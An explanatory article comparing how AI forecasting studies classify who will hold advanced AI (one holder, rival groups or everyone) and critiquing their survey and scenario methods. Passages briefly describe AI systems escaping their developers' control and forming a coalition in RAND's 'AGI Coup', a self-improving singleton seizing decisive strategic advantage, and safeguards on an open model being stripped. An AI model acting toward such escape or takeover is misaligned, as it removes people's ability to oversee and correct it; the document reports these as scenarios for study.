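# Who will hold advanced AI: one group, several rivals or everyone, as a variable in long-range forecasts

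## The three patterns and what they describe

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern what the technology will be able to do, and when. Some also cover who will have a highly capable AI system once it exists. A single company or government might keep it, several competitors might reach the same level at about the same time, or the system might end up on the internet for anyone to download. Forecasters treat this as a separate variable because two futures with identical technology can differ greatly depending on who holds it. A common name for this variable is diffusion. Economists also use that word for how fast businesses adopt a new tool, but here it means only how widely the capability is held.

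### One holder, several, or everyone

In the centralised pattern, the most capable AI stays inside one company, government programme or coalition. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe such a future in *AI and Geopolitics*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. The US government, alarmed by rapid progress, seizes control of AI development, perhaps together with allies such as Britain. It uses nationalisation and regulation to gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and skilled people. The paper compares this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

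The single holder could also be an international body. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, similar to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, which the United States drew up in 1946 to put atomic energy under international authority. A coalition counts as one holder as long as its members share a system and decide together how to use it. If they fall out and each leaves with a copy, the pattern changes to several rivals.

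In the multipolar pattern, several competing actors have AI of roughly equal capability and most others do not. The AI industry of the mid-2020s is an example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, and estimates that this would reduce the number of leading projects from "perhaps four" to perhaps one, which would be a move from the multipolar pattern to the centralised one. Because the multipolar pattern requires roughly equal capability, a field of four companies with one years ahead is closer to centralised than the number of companies suggests.

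In the decentralised pattern, highly capable AI is widely available, and many people or organisations can run it and change it. This usually happens when developers publish models for download, as the Chinese company Z.AI does. Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, have written a guide to the risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes models that any organisation in any country can inspect, adapt and deploy on its own terms. If the first developer to reach human-level AI published it this way, and ordinary users could afford to run it, AI would be decentralised. Publishing only weaker models would not be enough.

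The multipolar pattern differs from the decentralised one in whether outsiders can get the capability without asking one of the holders, not in how many holders there are. Twenty companies that all kept their systems to themselves would still be a multipolar world.

### Some terms

Most of these forecasts use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their milestone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other writers prefer the term "high-level machine intelligence" and sometimes set the bar lower. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) counts any system that can complete most human cognitive tasks. AI could easily meet this second definition years before it meets the first.

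Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Kilian and colleagues describe a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, a slow one as lasting decades, and intermediate cases as lasting from months to just under a decade.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. People often call such models open source, but as Tse and colleagues note, most releases leave out the training data and training procedure.

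The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time; the public frontier includes only those that developers have released. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) states that the term is relative to existing capabilities. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because someone builds a better one.

### Building, possession, use and control

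"Having" an AI system can mean being able to build one, holding a copy of its weights, being allowed to use it, or controlling what it does. Any one of these can spread without the others.

ChatGPT is very widely used, but its users do not possess the model. The service has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Users send requests over the internet to a model on OpenAI's servers, and they cannot copy it, alter its weights or keep an old version running when the company replaces it.

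OpenAI also decides who may use which of its products. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", personal agents that act without waiting for a prompt, and at first offered them only on its Pro plans and some business plans. In December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and extended the Pro and business versions to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It did not say whether people without a subscription will get them. Users have some control over particular actions, such as confirming each payment a dot makes, but only within limits that the company sets and can change.

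Publishing a model's weights immediately spreads possession of the model but barely spreads the ability to build one. As *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out, copying or downloading a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. People who have the weights may still be unable to use them, because the largest open-weight models need substantial compute and technical skill to run and modify, as Tse and colleagues observe. A student could legally keep such a model's weights on a hard drive but have no means of running it at home.

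The difference between building a dangerous AI system and possessing one matters particularly to governments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) identified three likely ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development: the proliferation of hardware, progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. More hardware and better algorithms let more people build a dangerous system, while a release gives one to people who could not have built it. Limits on chip sales might slow the building, but they could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

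Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues explain that after an open-weight release, these powers pass to whoever runs a copy. That person can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

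| System | Who can build one like it | Who holds the weights | Who may use it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI and a few rivals | OpenAI | More than a billion people | OpenAI; users direct individual tasks |
| A very large open-weight model | A few developers | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone with the hardware, or with access to a host | Whoever runs the copy |
| A secret government system | The government programme | The programme | Officials with clearance | The government |

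AI could also come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, a scenario Bengio and colleagues call "loss of control". Scenario writers generally treat this as a separate variable. The three patterns rest on the assumption that some person or organisation controls each system, and who holds the weights matters little if nobody does.

### Why forecasters care

Misuse is the most direct reason. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer see who is using the model or detect patterns of abuse. Anyone who removes the safeguards can also share the altered copy widely. Tse and colleagues think that for the largest models this danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because of the compute and skill required. Even so, the more people hold a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to do harm.

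Arms races depend on what each actor believes about its rivals as well as on what the rivals have. In the American takeover that Pavel and colleagues imagine, other governments could start their own AI programmes for fear of being left behind. An attempt to centralise AI might therefore set off a race.

Power could also become concentrated. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leading actor could at some point maintain its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global dominance. Forecasters call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) raises a more mundane, economic version of this concern for the British government. If a few firms dominate frontier development, much of the gain from AI goes to them, their investors and whoever controls the key inputs.

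Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights and misuse among the risks. Both arise because the developer no longer decides who gets the model. Someone who worries mostly about engineered pandemics and someone who worries mostly about dictatorship can therefore agree on what a pattern involves but disagree on whether to welcome it. Their preferences are evidence about which pattern will occur only to the extent that governments and developers share them and act on them.

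### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a consistent story about a possible future, while a forecast gives a probability that something will happen. Many studies of AI present scenarios without probabilities, which is quite reasonable.

The Government Office for Science, for example, has five scenarios for 2030 that combine six uncertainties, one of which is "Distribution and model access". It treats estimating the scenarios' likelihood as outside the scope of the work. The scenarios are meant to help officials test a policy against several different futures and see where it fails, so each future only has to be plausible. The office also argues that some uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve, in which case a probability would make the exercise look more precise than it is.

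Assigning probabilities to these scenarios would be awkward for two reasons. First, they assume that the British government does not intervene, so that departments can add their own policies and compare the results, but a forecast has to include what governments will do. Second, the scenarios overlap. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each, and perhaps to move from one to another, so 100 percent cannot sensibly be divided among the five.

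Internal consistency is a poor guide to probability in any case. Suppose that a scenario specifies an outcome for each of six uncertainties, that each outcome has a 70 percent chance, and that they are independent. The chance of all six together is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent. Every detail makes the story more vivid and the whole of it less likely. (Real uncertainties are not independent, which changes the figure, but adding a detail can never make a story more probable.)

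Scenarios can also be used to identify constraints that would determine which course history takes. Takahashi (2023) does this in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, which disclaims prediction and considers constraints such as the energy that computation requires and the delay that the speed of light imposes on widely scattered machines. Some organisations produce both scenarios and forecasts but keep them separate. The OECD published four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and meeting notes from the OECD (2024) describe a separate exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to assign probabilities to future AI developments.

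Other studies separate scenarios from forecasts less clearly. Kilian and colleagues say they do not aim to predict any specific technological path, yet they asked experts to rate the likelihood of each of their possible conditions. The Government Office for Science gives no odds on its scenarios, but its key findings include a forecast, with no probability attached, that the frontier AI market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030.

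### The need for a date or a capability level

The pattern can change quite quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in a few months. For example, one company could build the first AI able to run a research laboratory in January, two rivals could match it by June, and somebody could publish the weights of an equally good model the following spring. Forecasters who had predicted centralised, multipolar or decentralised AI could then all claim to have been right.

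Forecasters therefore have to specify when their forecast applies. They can name a date, as the Government Office for Science does with 2030, or a capability level, as Kilian and colleagues do by asking about the situation when high-level machine intelligence is developed. The two approaches coincide only if the capability arrives in the chosen year. Forecasters who name a capability should also specify how long after its first appearance the forecast applies, because whoever builds a system first will normally be its only holder for at least a moment. A few months either way would make little difference if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the first developer's AI could be far beyond human level before a second developer reaches that level.

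A forecast that gives a date but no capability level is ambiguous, because the patterns can exist side by side. In 2030, for example, three companies might have the best AI while everyone has AI as good as the best of 2026. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but that nobody can reverse this. New models keep arriving, though, and many of them start out closed. The Government Office for Science expects roughly this mixture, with a few firms at the frontier and widely available models behind it.

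## How scenario studies define the variable

A forecast is much less ambiguous if it names a date and a capability level, but scenario writers still use the names of the patterns differently. One RAND study classifies a world in which only the United States and China have AGI as "decentralized", while most other writers would call it multipolar. A reader who compares studies by their labels could therefore mistake a difference in terminology for a difference in forecasts.

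### Kilian's three conditions

The definitions closest to the three patterns come from Kilian and colleagues. They built their scenarios by morphological analysis, which means listing the variables that matter, listing the conditions each could take, combining them all and discarding the combinations that contradict themselves. They have 14 variables, which they call dimensions. Six concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes and how suddenly. Three concern its social setting, such as whether there is an arms race, and five concern control, such as the strength of international governance. With three or four conditions to each, there are 15,116,544 possible futures. (The paper counts 47 conditions, but this figure comes from multiplying out 46, which is also how many its results list.)

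Diffusion is one of the six technological dimensions. Its decentralised condition is that AI systems are widely available through open-source networks when high-level machine intelligence arrives, that they need few resources, and that citizens gain "inordinate power". Some of these predictions could be true without the others. If a published human-level model needed a large data centre to run, for example, most of the power would go to whoever owned the data centres. An expert who expected this future would have no obvious way to rate the condition.

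The multipolar condition is met when only leading companies make the discoveries, in several countries and with technological parity. Read literally, this excludes two governments with equally advanced secret programmes, and also three equally matched companies in California.

In the centralised condition, one laboratory or government programme discovers the system and keeps it. This includes systems that come from a company's special projects (Google X is the example given), surprise discoveries or accidents. The discoverer must also confine the system, so a laboratory that built the first one but had its weights stolen a week later would not qualify. Strictly, an alliance of states would not qualify either.

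Alliances appear under a different dimension, which covers the kind of actor that develops the first advanced system: a coalition of states, a country, an institution or an individual. Another covers the region where this happens. Separating who gets there first from how many end up with the capability is sensible, but the two overlap. The authors consider an individual inventor more likely where research stays open-source and resource requirements are low, which repeats most of the decentralised condition.

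The surveyed experts rated the multipolar condition the most likely of the three, but they rated it as a whole, including companies and several countries.

An earlier draft of the survey's definitions, *Definitions for Conditions*, calls the dimension "distribution" and its conditions wide, moderate and concentrated. The text under each label is almost the same as in the published version. The draft labels suggest a scale, with several rival companies halfway between one holder and everybody. The published labels are better because they suggest three different kinds of world, and having more holders is not the same as having open access.

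The experts' answers show some sign of a simpler, two-way division. Kilian and colleagues found two groups of conditions with correlated ratings. One included both multipolar and decentralised diffusion, along with cooperation and timelines of over 40 years. The other included centralised diffusion, fast takeoff, an arms race and timelines of under 20 years.

The study then clusters the ratings into four scenarios, and the terms it uses for one of them seem to conflict. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, intelligence emerges from many AI agents communicating across networks. The study assigns this scenario "distributed diffusion", but a few sentences later lists multipolar diffusion and monopolisation among its key aspects. "Distributed" probably describes where the agents run rather than who holds them. One company could own every agent in such a network, even if they ran on a million devices.

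### RAND's two rows

Two years after *AI and Geopolitics*, RAND researchers returned to the subject in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out eight scenarios by combining two levels of centralisation in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes: AGI could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because something halts its development.

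The team reviewed the literature and drafted scenarios, then tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and revised them. The interviewees regularly named centralisation as an important influence on the outcome. The team also liked the variable because American policy can affect it, for instance through export controls on chips. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and they acknowledge that the scenarios may share the blind spots of the interviewees, who were mostly AI experts.

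In the text, the centralisation axis runs from a single actor or small coalition to many actors able to develop AGI. The table, however, has only two rows, one in which a single actor leads and one, labelled decentralised, in which "multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI". A contest between two superpowers therefore falls in the same row as a world in which almost anyone can build AGI. The last column below re-sorts the eight stories into the three patterns.

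| Scenario | RAND's row | Outcome | Who has AGI in the story | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Decentralised | Strengthens the US | Companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan | Multipolar |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | Strengthens adversaries | The US and China, about equally | Multipolar |
| The Wild Frontier | Decentralised | Weakens both | States, companies, political radicals and perhaps individuals | Decentralised |
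| The Corked Bottle | Decentralised | Halted | The US and China keep working on it behind a treaty | Multipolar, if they succeed |
| The New '90s | Centralised | Strengthens the US | American companies under government control; others are over a year behind | Centralised |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralised | Strengthens adversaries | China leads in putting AGI to use | Unclear |
| The AGI Coup | Centralised | Weakens both | A few racing companies, until the AGIs escape their control | Multipolar, then none |
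| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralised | Halted | Nobody yet; China contemplates force as the American lead grows | Heading for centralised |

Of the four decentralised scenarios, only the Wild Frontier has widely available AGI, because developers publish powerful models, thieves steal model weights, or AGI turns out to be cheap to develop. In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can develop it.

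The centralised row also mixes different kinds of scenario. "The New '90s" has several American companies, which count as one actor because Washington has taken direct control of AI. In "the AGI Coup", a few well-resourced companies race one another, as in the other row, and the single dominant actor at the end is a coalition of AGIs. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains its advantage by commercialising AGI and building it into society, which economists call diffusion, and the United States could have equally good systems.

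Pavel and colleagues warn that their two axes are not fully independent. If training becomes cheaper, more developers can build powerful AI, which makes it harder for the United States to dominate and weakens its protectionist policies. Governments' decisions before and during development in turn affect how centralised it becomes. The table therefore cannot show that centralisation causes any particular outcome. Its cells are not equally plausible, and it has as many centralised scenarios as decentralised ones because of how it is laid out.

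### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also used morphological analysis, but with narrower variables. Its researchers started with 25 candidates and kept nine that mattered for policy decisions and were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each of the nine is a question with a yes-or-no answer, which makes 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. Three of them concern who has advanced AI:

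- **Clear front-runner.** One developer, which may be a company, a government or an international consortium, is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- **Narrow American lead.** The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- **Powerful open-weight models.** The public can get the weights of at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros).

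The big advantage of separate questions is that they allow mixed outcomes, which fit poorly into a three-way choice. One developer might be a year ahead of its rivals while the public has very strong open models, which would be a yes to the first and third questions. Or several American companies could be level with each other and all more than a year ahead of China, which would be a no to the first two.

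The centre's account of its method defines a narrow American lead inconsistently. The list of parameters gives it as less than one year, but a later passage on discarded combinations gives it as at least one year. Only the first definition fits that passage's reasoning. The researchers discarded worlds with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless an international agreement coordinates development. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, which contradicts a lead of less than a year. If "narrow" meant at least a year, the two answers would be compatible and the researchers would have had no reason to discard the combination.

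Even with the right definition, the rule discards scenarios that are not contradictory. Suppose a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone. There would be a clear front-runner, and the American lead would count as less than a year because the United States would have no lead. The rule would exclude this scenario, and the process might also have excluded RAND's Authoritarian Advantage.

The researchers also left out worlds that have powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. They thought such worlds were plausible but less useful to policymakers than ones where something goes wrong. This is reasonable in a planning exercise, but it means the number of disasters in the scenarios is not evidence of how open models would turn out. The centre considered giving likelihoods for the scenarios but decided against it.

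The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, on two simpler axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. "Centralised" means a single dominant actor and "decentralised" several competing ones, much as in RAND's table. In *Advanced AI*, which collects the full stories, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede that the axes "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

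The stories use "decentralised" in another sense, the one Kilian and colleagues use, where the public has the capability. In the ending called Decentralised Mayhem, an American company publishes the weights of an agent that rivals the best closed system and has safeguards against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards, and hackers everywhere start using the uncensored copies.

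The Big AI scenario is harder to place. Three American companies are almost level, two more follow closely, and by early 2027 Chinese firms are over a year behind. Five competing companies count as decentralised on the published axis, yet the scenario is about a few firms coming to dominate. In one ending, the five are rumoured to have quietly agreed to divide the world market, and if that were true, it would be debatable whether they still counted as five actors.

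### Takahashi's singleton

Takahashi treats diffusion as fixed rather than as a variable, assuming that inventions spread at a constant rate until everyone shares them and that temporary imbalances of power even out. The paper leaves open whether one agent can win permanently before the others catch up. These agents are AI systems. The paper barely mentions the companies or governments that own them, perhaps because it first appeared in Japanese in 2018, years before ChatGPT.

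In the singleton scenario, one AI keeps improving itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Under Takahashi's strict definition, an AI has such an advantage only if it can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents.

In the multipolar scenario, one system could technically still prevail over the others and become a singleton, but something outside the technology, such as a treaty, prevents this. In the ecosystem scenario, the technology's own limits rule out a singleton, and a network of interdependent agents develops that society cannot switch off, just as it cannot switch off the internet or the power grid. In the upper-bound scenario, engineered machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

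"Multipolar" therefore refers to the reason nobody has won, and has little to do with how many parties hold the technology. Ten equally matched superintelligences would be multipolar if one of them could in principle break away, and an ecosystem if none could. Takahashi accepts that the multipolar scenario could count as a type of ecosystem, differing only in that a breakaway is possible.

Which scenario occurs depends on six constraints. Two of them, whether machines can act autonomously and whether they can redesign themselves, determine whether AI gets past the upper bound. Another two are physical. Computation needs energy, though Takahashi calculates that physics allows a mass-market device with the computing power of a human brain. To improve its hardware, an AI must also run experiments. These take as long as the physical processes involved, and simulating new physics usually takes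 even longer.

The other two constraints concern competition. An agent gains an advantage by predicting its opponents' actions faster than they can respond, but the difficulty of prediction tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem. For example, if each extra move of foresight doubled the computation required, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power could predict only about ten moves further ahead. Takahashi concludes that an agent needs an overwhelming advantage, not just a slight one, to be safe from rivals. The last constraint is distance, because an agent with computers all over the planet has to wait for signals to travel between them.

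This makes a singleton difficult but not impossible. An AI might take control of most of the world's computing resources, or upgrade its own hardware so fast that a small lead grows exponentially. An agent might also get far enough ahead by luck to make its advantage permanent before the others could catch up.

### Classifying December 2026

These schemes can be tested on the world of December 2026, assuming its leading AI systems are capable enough for the definitions to apply. The strongest public models come from three American companies. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At the end of October, it had ranked another Google model first. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months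 behind.

Multipolar is the nearest of Kilian's three conditions, but it does not quite fit. The condition requires parity across several countries, and the top three companies are all American. Chinese developers could supply the second country if being some months behind counts as parity. But they publish many of their models, and if those models are equal to the best, then AI of the highest quality is available to anyone who downloads it, which is a large part of the decentralised condition. The Chinese models have to be good enough to make China a peer and at the same time not good enough for their publication to matter. (China might also have better models that it keeps closed, which would solve the problem.)

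The world is currently decentralised under both RAND's scheme and the Centre for Future Generations' axis, because several actors are in a tight race. RAND's four outcomes do not apply yet, since they compare national power before and after AGI. The answers to the centre's separate questions are more informative: there is no clear front-runner, and the American lead looks narrow, at least among released models.

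None of Takahashi's scenarios has happened. No AI has a decisive strategic advantage, no treaty is preventing an AI from gaining one, and nobody has demonstrated a technical ceiling. The scheme describes possible end points of AI development, so it is of little use for describing the years before one is reached.

| Scheme | December 2026 | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | Multipolar, loosely | Whether Chinese developers count as equals |
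| Pavel and colleagues | Decentralised | Whether a gap of some months is a tight race |
| Centre for Future Generations, questions | No front-runner; narrow American lead; open models unsettled | Unreleased models, and how much compute went into the open ones |
| Centre for Future Generations, published axis | Decentralised | Whether three companies are one actor or several |
| Takahashi | None yet | Whether anyone can still break away |

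The question about powerful open-weight models is unsettled partly because outsiders often do not know how much compute a developer used. The threshold has also become less useful. When the centre finished its scenarios in April 2025, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁷, about twice that, was a reasonable way to pick out models more powerful than any that existed, but in one of the centre's scenarios the largest public models are well past it by mid-2026.

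Training compute turned out to be a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If someone published the weights of one of those frontier models, anyone could download it, but the answer to the centre's question would still be no, because the model's training compute would be less than a tenth of the threshold.

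The centre's own work suggests that a model could be both powerful and public without coming near its threshold of 10²⁷ operations. According to the notes on its projections, capability does not depend on compute alone, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. In its Plateau scenario, developers use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to fit nearly state-of-the-art AI onto phones and laptops. In two of the scenarios, governments restrict the publication of models above 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

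A model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP is probably still powerful, so a forecaster would learn something from a yes but very little from a no. It would be better to ask about capability directly, for instance whether the public can download a model that matches the best closed model of six months earlier.

### What a definition has to settle

Defining the variable first requires a rule about who counts as an actor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are three actors if the unit is the company and one if it is the country. If the US government took control of all three, as in the New '90s, the world would go from multipolar to centralised without any change in the technology. A workable rule would count two organisations separately if each could deploy its best system against the other's wishes. A forecaster using this rule could still mistake a secret cartel for several independent actors.

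The definition also needs a threshold for how large a gap ends parity. Kilian and colleagues give no figure. The Centre for Future Generations uses one year, and in RAND's New '90s, rivals are more than a year behind. A year is easy to understand, but how much progress it represents depends on the speed of research. One of the centre's nine questions is whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. If it did, a one-year lead would represent at least as much progress as three years did before. Forecasters who expect progress to speed up should therefore define the gap by what the systems can do, or use a threshold shorter than a year.

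Finally, a definition of the variable has to specify whether it covers building AI, holding the weights, using the system or controlling it. RAND's rows are mainly about building, and so is the centre's front-runner question. The centre's open-weight question is about holding the weights. Kilian's centralised condition combines building and holding, and Takahashi's singleton is about control over everyone else.

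One forecast that would meet these requirements is that, on 31 December 2030, at least two organisations that do not answer to each other will hold the weights of an AI able to do most human intellectual work, and nobody else will be able to download such an AI that is three months or less behind the best. Changing the three-month tolerance can change the classification. For the models of December 2026, a tolerance of one month would make the world multipolar, while a tolerance of a year would count the downloadable Chinese models as equal to the best and make it decentralised, at least for anyone with the hardware to run them.

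## What likelihoods forecasters have given

Few published forecasts come close to meeting those requirements. Most answer a related question, such as whether one company will dominate the world economy or how much harm a concentration of power would do. The most direct estimate comes from a 2022 survey in which Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate each of their three diffusion conditions.

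### The 2022 survey

The researchers recruited widely, because few people know the whole subject well. They approached university groups and other organisations that study AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, machine-learning researchers, and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence. They also sought volunteers on AI alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk.

Respondents read a description of each condition and rated how likely it was to occur. A separate set of questions covered how much impact the condition would have on society and security if it occurred. The researchers received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, probably because the impact questions required more speculation.

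Respondents also rated their own expertise as basic, intermediate or expert. Those with basic knowledge gave widely scattered scores, while the other two groups stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues think experience favours moderate judgements. They may be right, but agreement among the more experienced respondents doesn't make their scores accurate.

| Condition | Likelihood (79 responses) | Impact (42 responses) |
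|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Decentralised | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Centralised | 0.38 | 0.75 |

A high impact score roughly means a dangerous or disruptive outcome. For example, fast takeoff scored 0.88 and international cooperation scored 0.13. Respondents therefore considered centralised AI both the least likely and the most disruptive of the three patterns.

The survey paper links the low likelihood for centralised AI to growing doubts about an older argument, in which one system suddenly improves itself and leaves everyone else behind. That argument was popular in the AI risk community, from which the survey recruited many of its respondents. If recruitment biased the result, it probably raised the score for centralised AI, which makes the low score more meaningful.

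### Why the scores are not probabilities

The three likelihoods add up to 1.53, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The total is too high because the researchers told respondents to rate each condition independently. They also presented the task as ranking rather than prediction.

In all 14 dimensions, the scores add up to more than 1. For example, the scores for AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years total 1.51, although only one of these can be true. The paper still reports the scores as percentages and at one point describes the 0.66 for 20 to 40 years as "almost 70 percent probability".

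Overlap between the conditions could explain some of the excess. The paper states that not all of its conditions are mutually exclusive, and capable open models might be widely available while several leading companies stay level with one another. But AI cannot be both confined to one laboratory and held by several leading companies, and the scores for centralised and multipolar AI alone add up to 1.04.

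Dividing each score by 1.53 makes the scores sum to 100 percent, with 43 percent for multipolar, 32 percent for decentralised and 25 percent for centralised. This assumes that respondents overrated every condition by the same proportion. If they instead overrated every condition by the same amount, the correction is to subtract about 0.18 from each score, which gives 48, 31 and 20 percent. The survey provides no basis for choosing between the two methods. Both also assume that one of the three conditions must come true, although the definitions don't cover every possible outcome.

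The order of the scores is more reliable than their size. The average likelihood across the 46 conditions is about 0.54. Multipolar AI is well above that and decentralised AI slightly below it, while only five conditions scored lower than centralised AI. The gap of 0.28 between multipolar and centralised is probably not due to chance. With 79 respondents, a gap that large would be unusual even if their answers had been spread as widely as the scale allows. The gap of 0.11 between decentralised and centralised is less reliable, and another 79 people might have reversed it.

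The survey also reflects opinion in 2022. Respondents gave their highest timeline score to AI arriving in 20 to 40 years, so many were presumably picturing the 2040s or 2050s. If the same people now expect advanced AI much sooner, some might also rate a single holder as more likely, since ratings for early arrival and for a single holder tended to rise together.

### From ratings to four scenarios

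Kilian and colleagues next combined the conditions into 1,120 pairs and averaged the likelihood and impact scores within each pair. For example, AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair's likelihood was 0.53.

The researchers sorted these pairs into four groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm. It starts with four provisional centres and assigns each pair to the nearest one, then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose the number of groups, since k-means produces as many as the user requests. They then matched each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story for each group.

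| Scenario | Pattern | Takeoff | Arrival of advanced AI | The study's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Decentralised | Slow | After about 2062 | Medium to low likelihood, low impact |
| Accelerating Change | Multipolar | Moderate and competitive | About 2042 to 2062 | One of the more plausible |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | "Distributed", with multipolar features | Unexpected | About 2042 to 2062 | Somewhat to very likely, low impact |
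| Emergence | Centralised | Fast | Before 2042 | Somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

Averaging the scores is a flaw in this method. Emergence combines centralised AI, which scored 0.38, with a fast takeoff, which scored 0.45, for an average of 0.415. But if the scores were probabilities, the chance of both could be no higher than 0.38, the chance of the less likely one. If the two were independent, it would be 0.38 × 0.45, or about 0.17. The right figure would probably be between 0.17 and 0.38, because a fast takeoff makes a single holder more likely.

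Averaging two unequal probabilities always overstates the chance that both conditions will come true, because that chance can't exceed the lower probability and the average always does. The error is much larger for a whole scenario. Fourteen independent conditions with a probability of 0.54 each would all come true about once in 5,600 tries, but their average probability would still be 0.54.

The correlations between the ratings cannot correct this, because they show only which beliefs go together. To estimate the chance of both events happening, the researchers would have had to ask how likely centralised AI would be if takeoff were fast.

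The clustering is also weak because k-means groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not their conditions could plausibly occur together. Accelerating Change, for instance, combines fairly good governance and safety standards with a geopolitical contest, a combination the paper calls less intuitive.

The earlier consistency check should have removed combinations that make no sense, but it seems to have removed very few. If the three forms of superintelligence in the paper's appendix count as one more dimension, there are 1,119 possible pairs of conditions from different dimensions, almost exactly the number the researchers used.

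The four stories may still be useful for planning, but the original ratings are a better guide to which pattern will occur, because the stories' likelihood labels are not evidence about that.

### How much harm each pattern might do

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much more recent figures for harm. The figures come from a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

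For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts saw an 18.0 percent chance that power centralisation would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They saw a 16.6 percent chance for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates fell to 11 and 7 percent respectively.

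The chance that a pattern causes a catastrophe depends on both how likely the pattern is and how dangerous it would be. An 18 percent risk could come from a pattern with a 90 percent chance of occurring and a 20 percent chance of ending badly, or the other way round. These figures therefore do not show that a centralised world is slightly more likely than a multipolar one.

The two risks do not match the patterns neatly either. The study defines power centralisation as concentration within "certain entities or groups", which could easily include five rival companies. If those companies were also racing, the same world would have both risks.

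These estimates are probably somewhat high. The respondents were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

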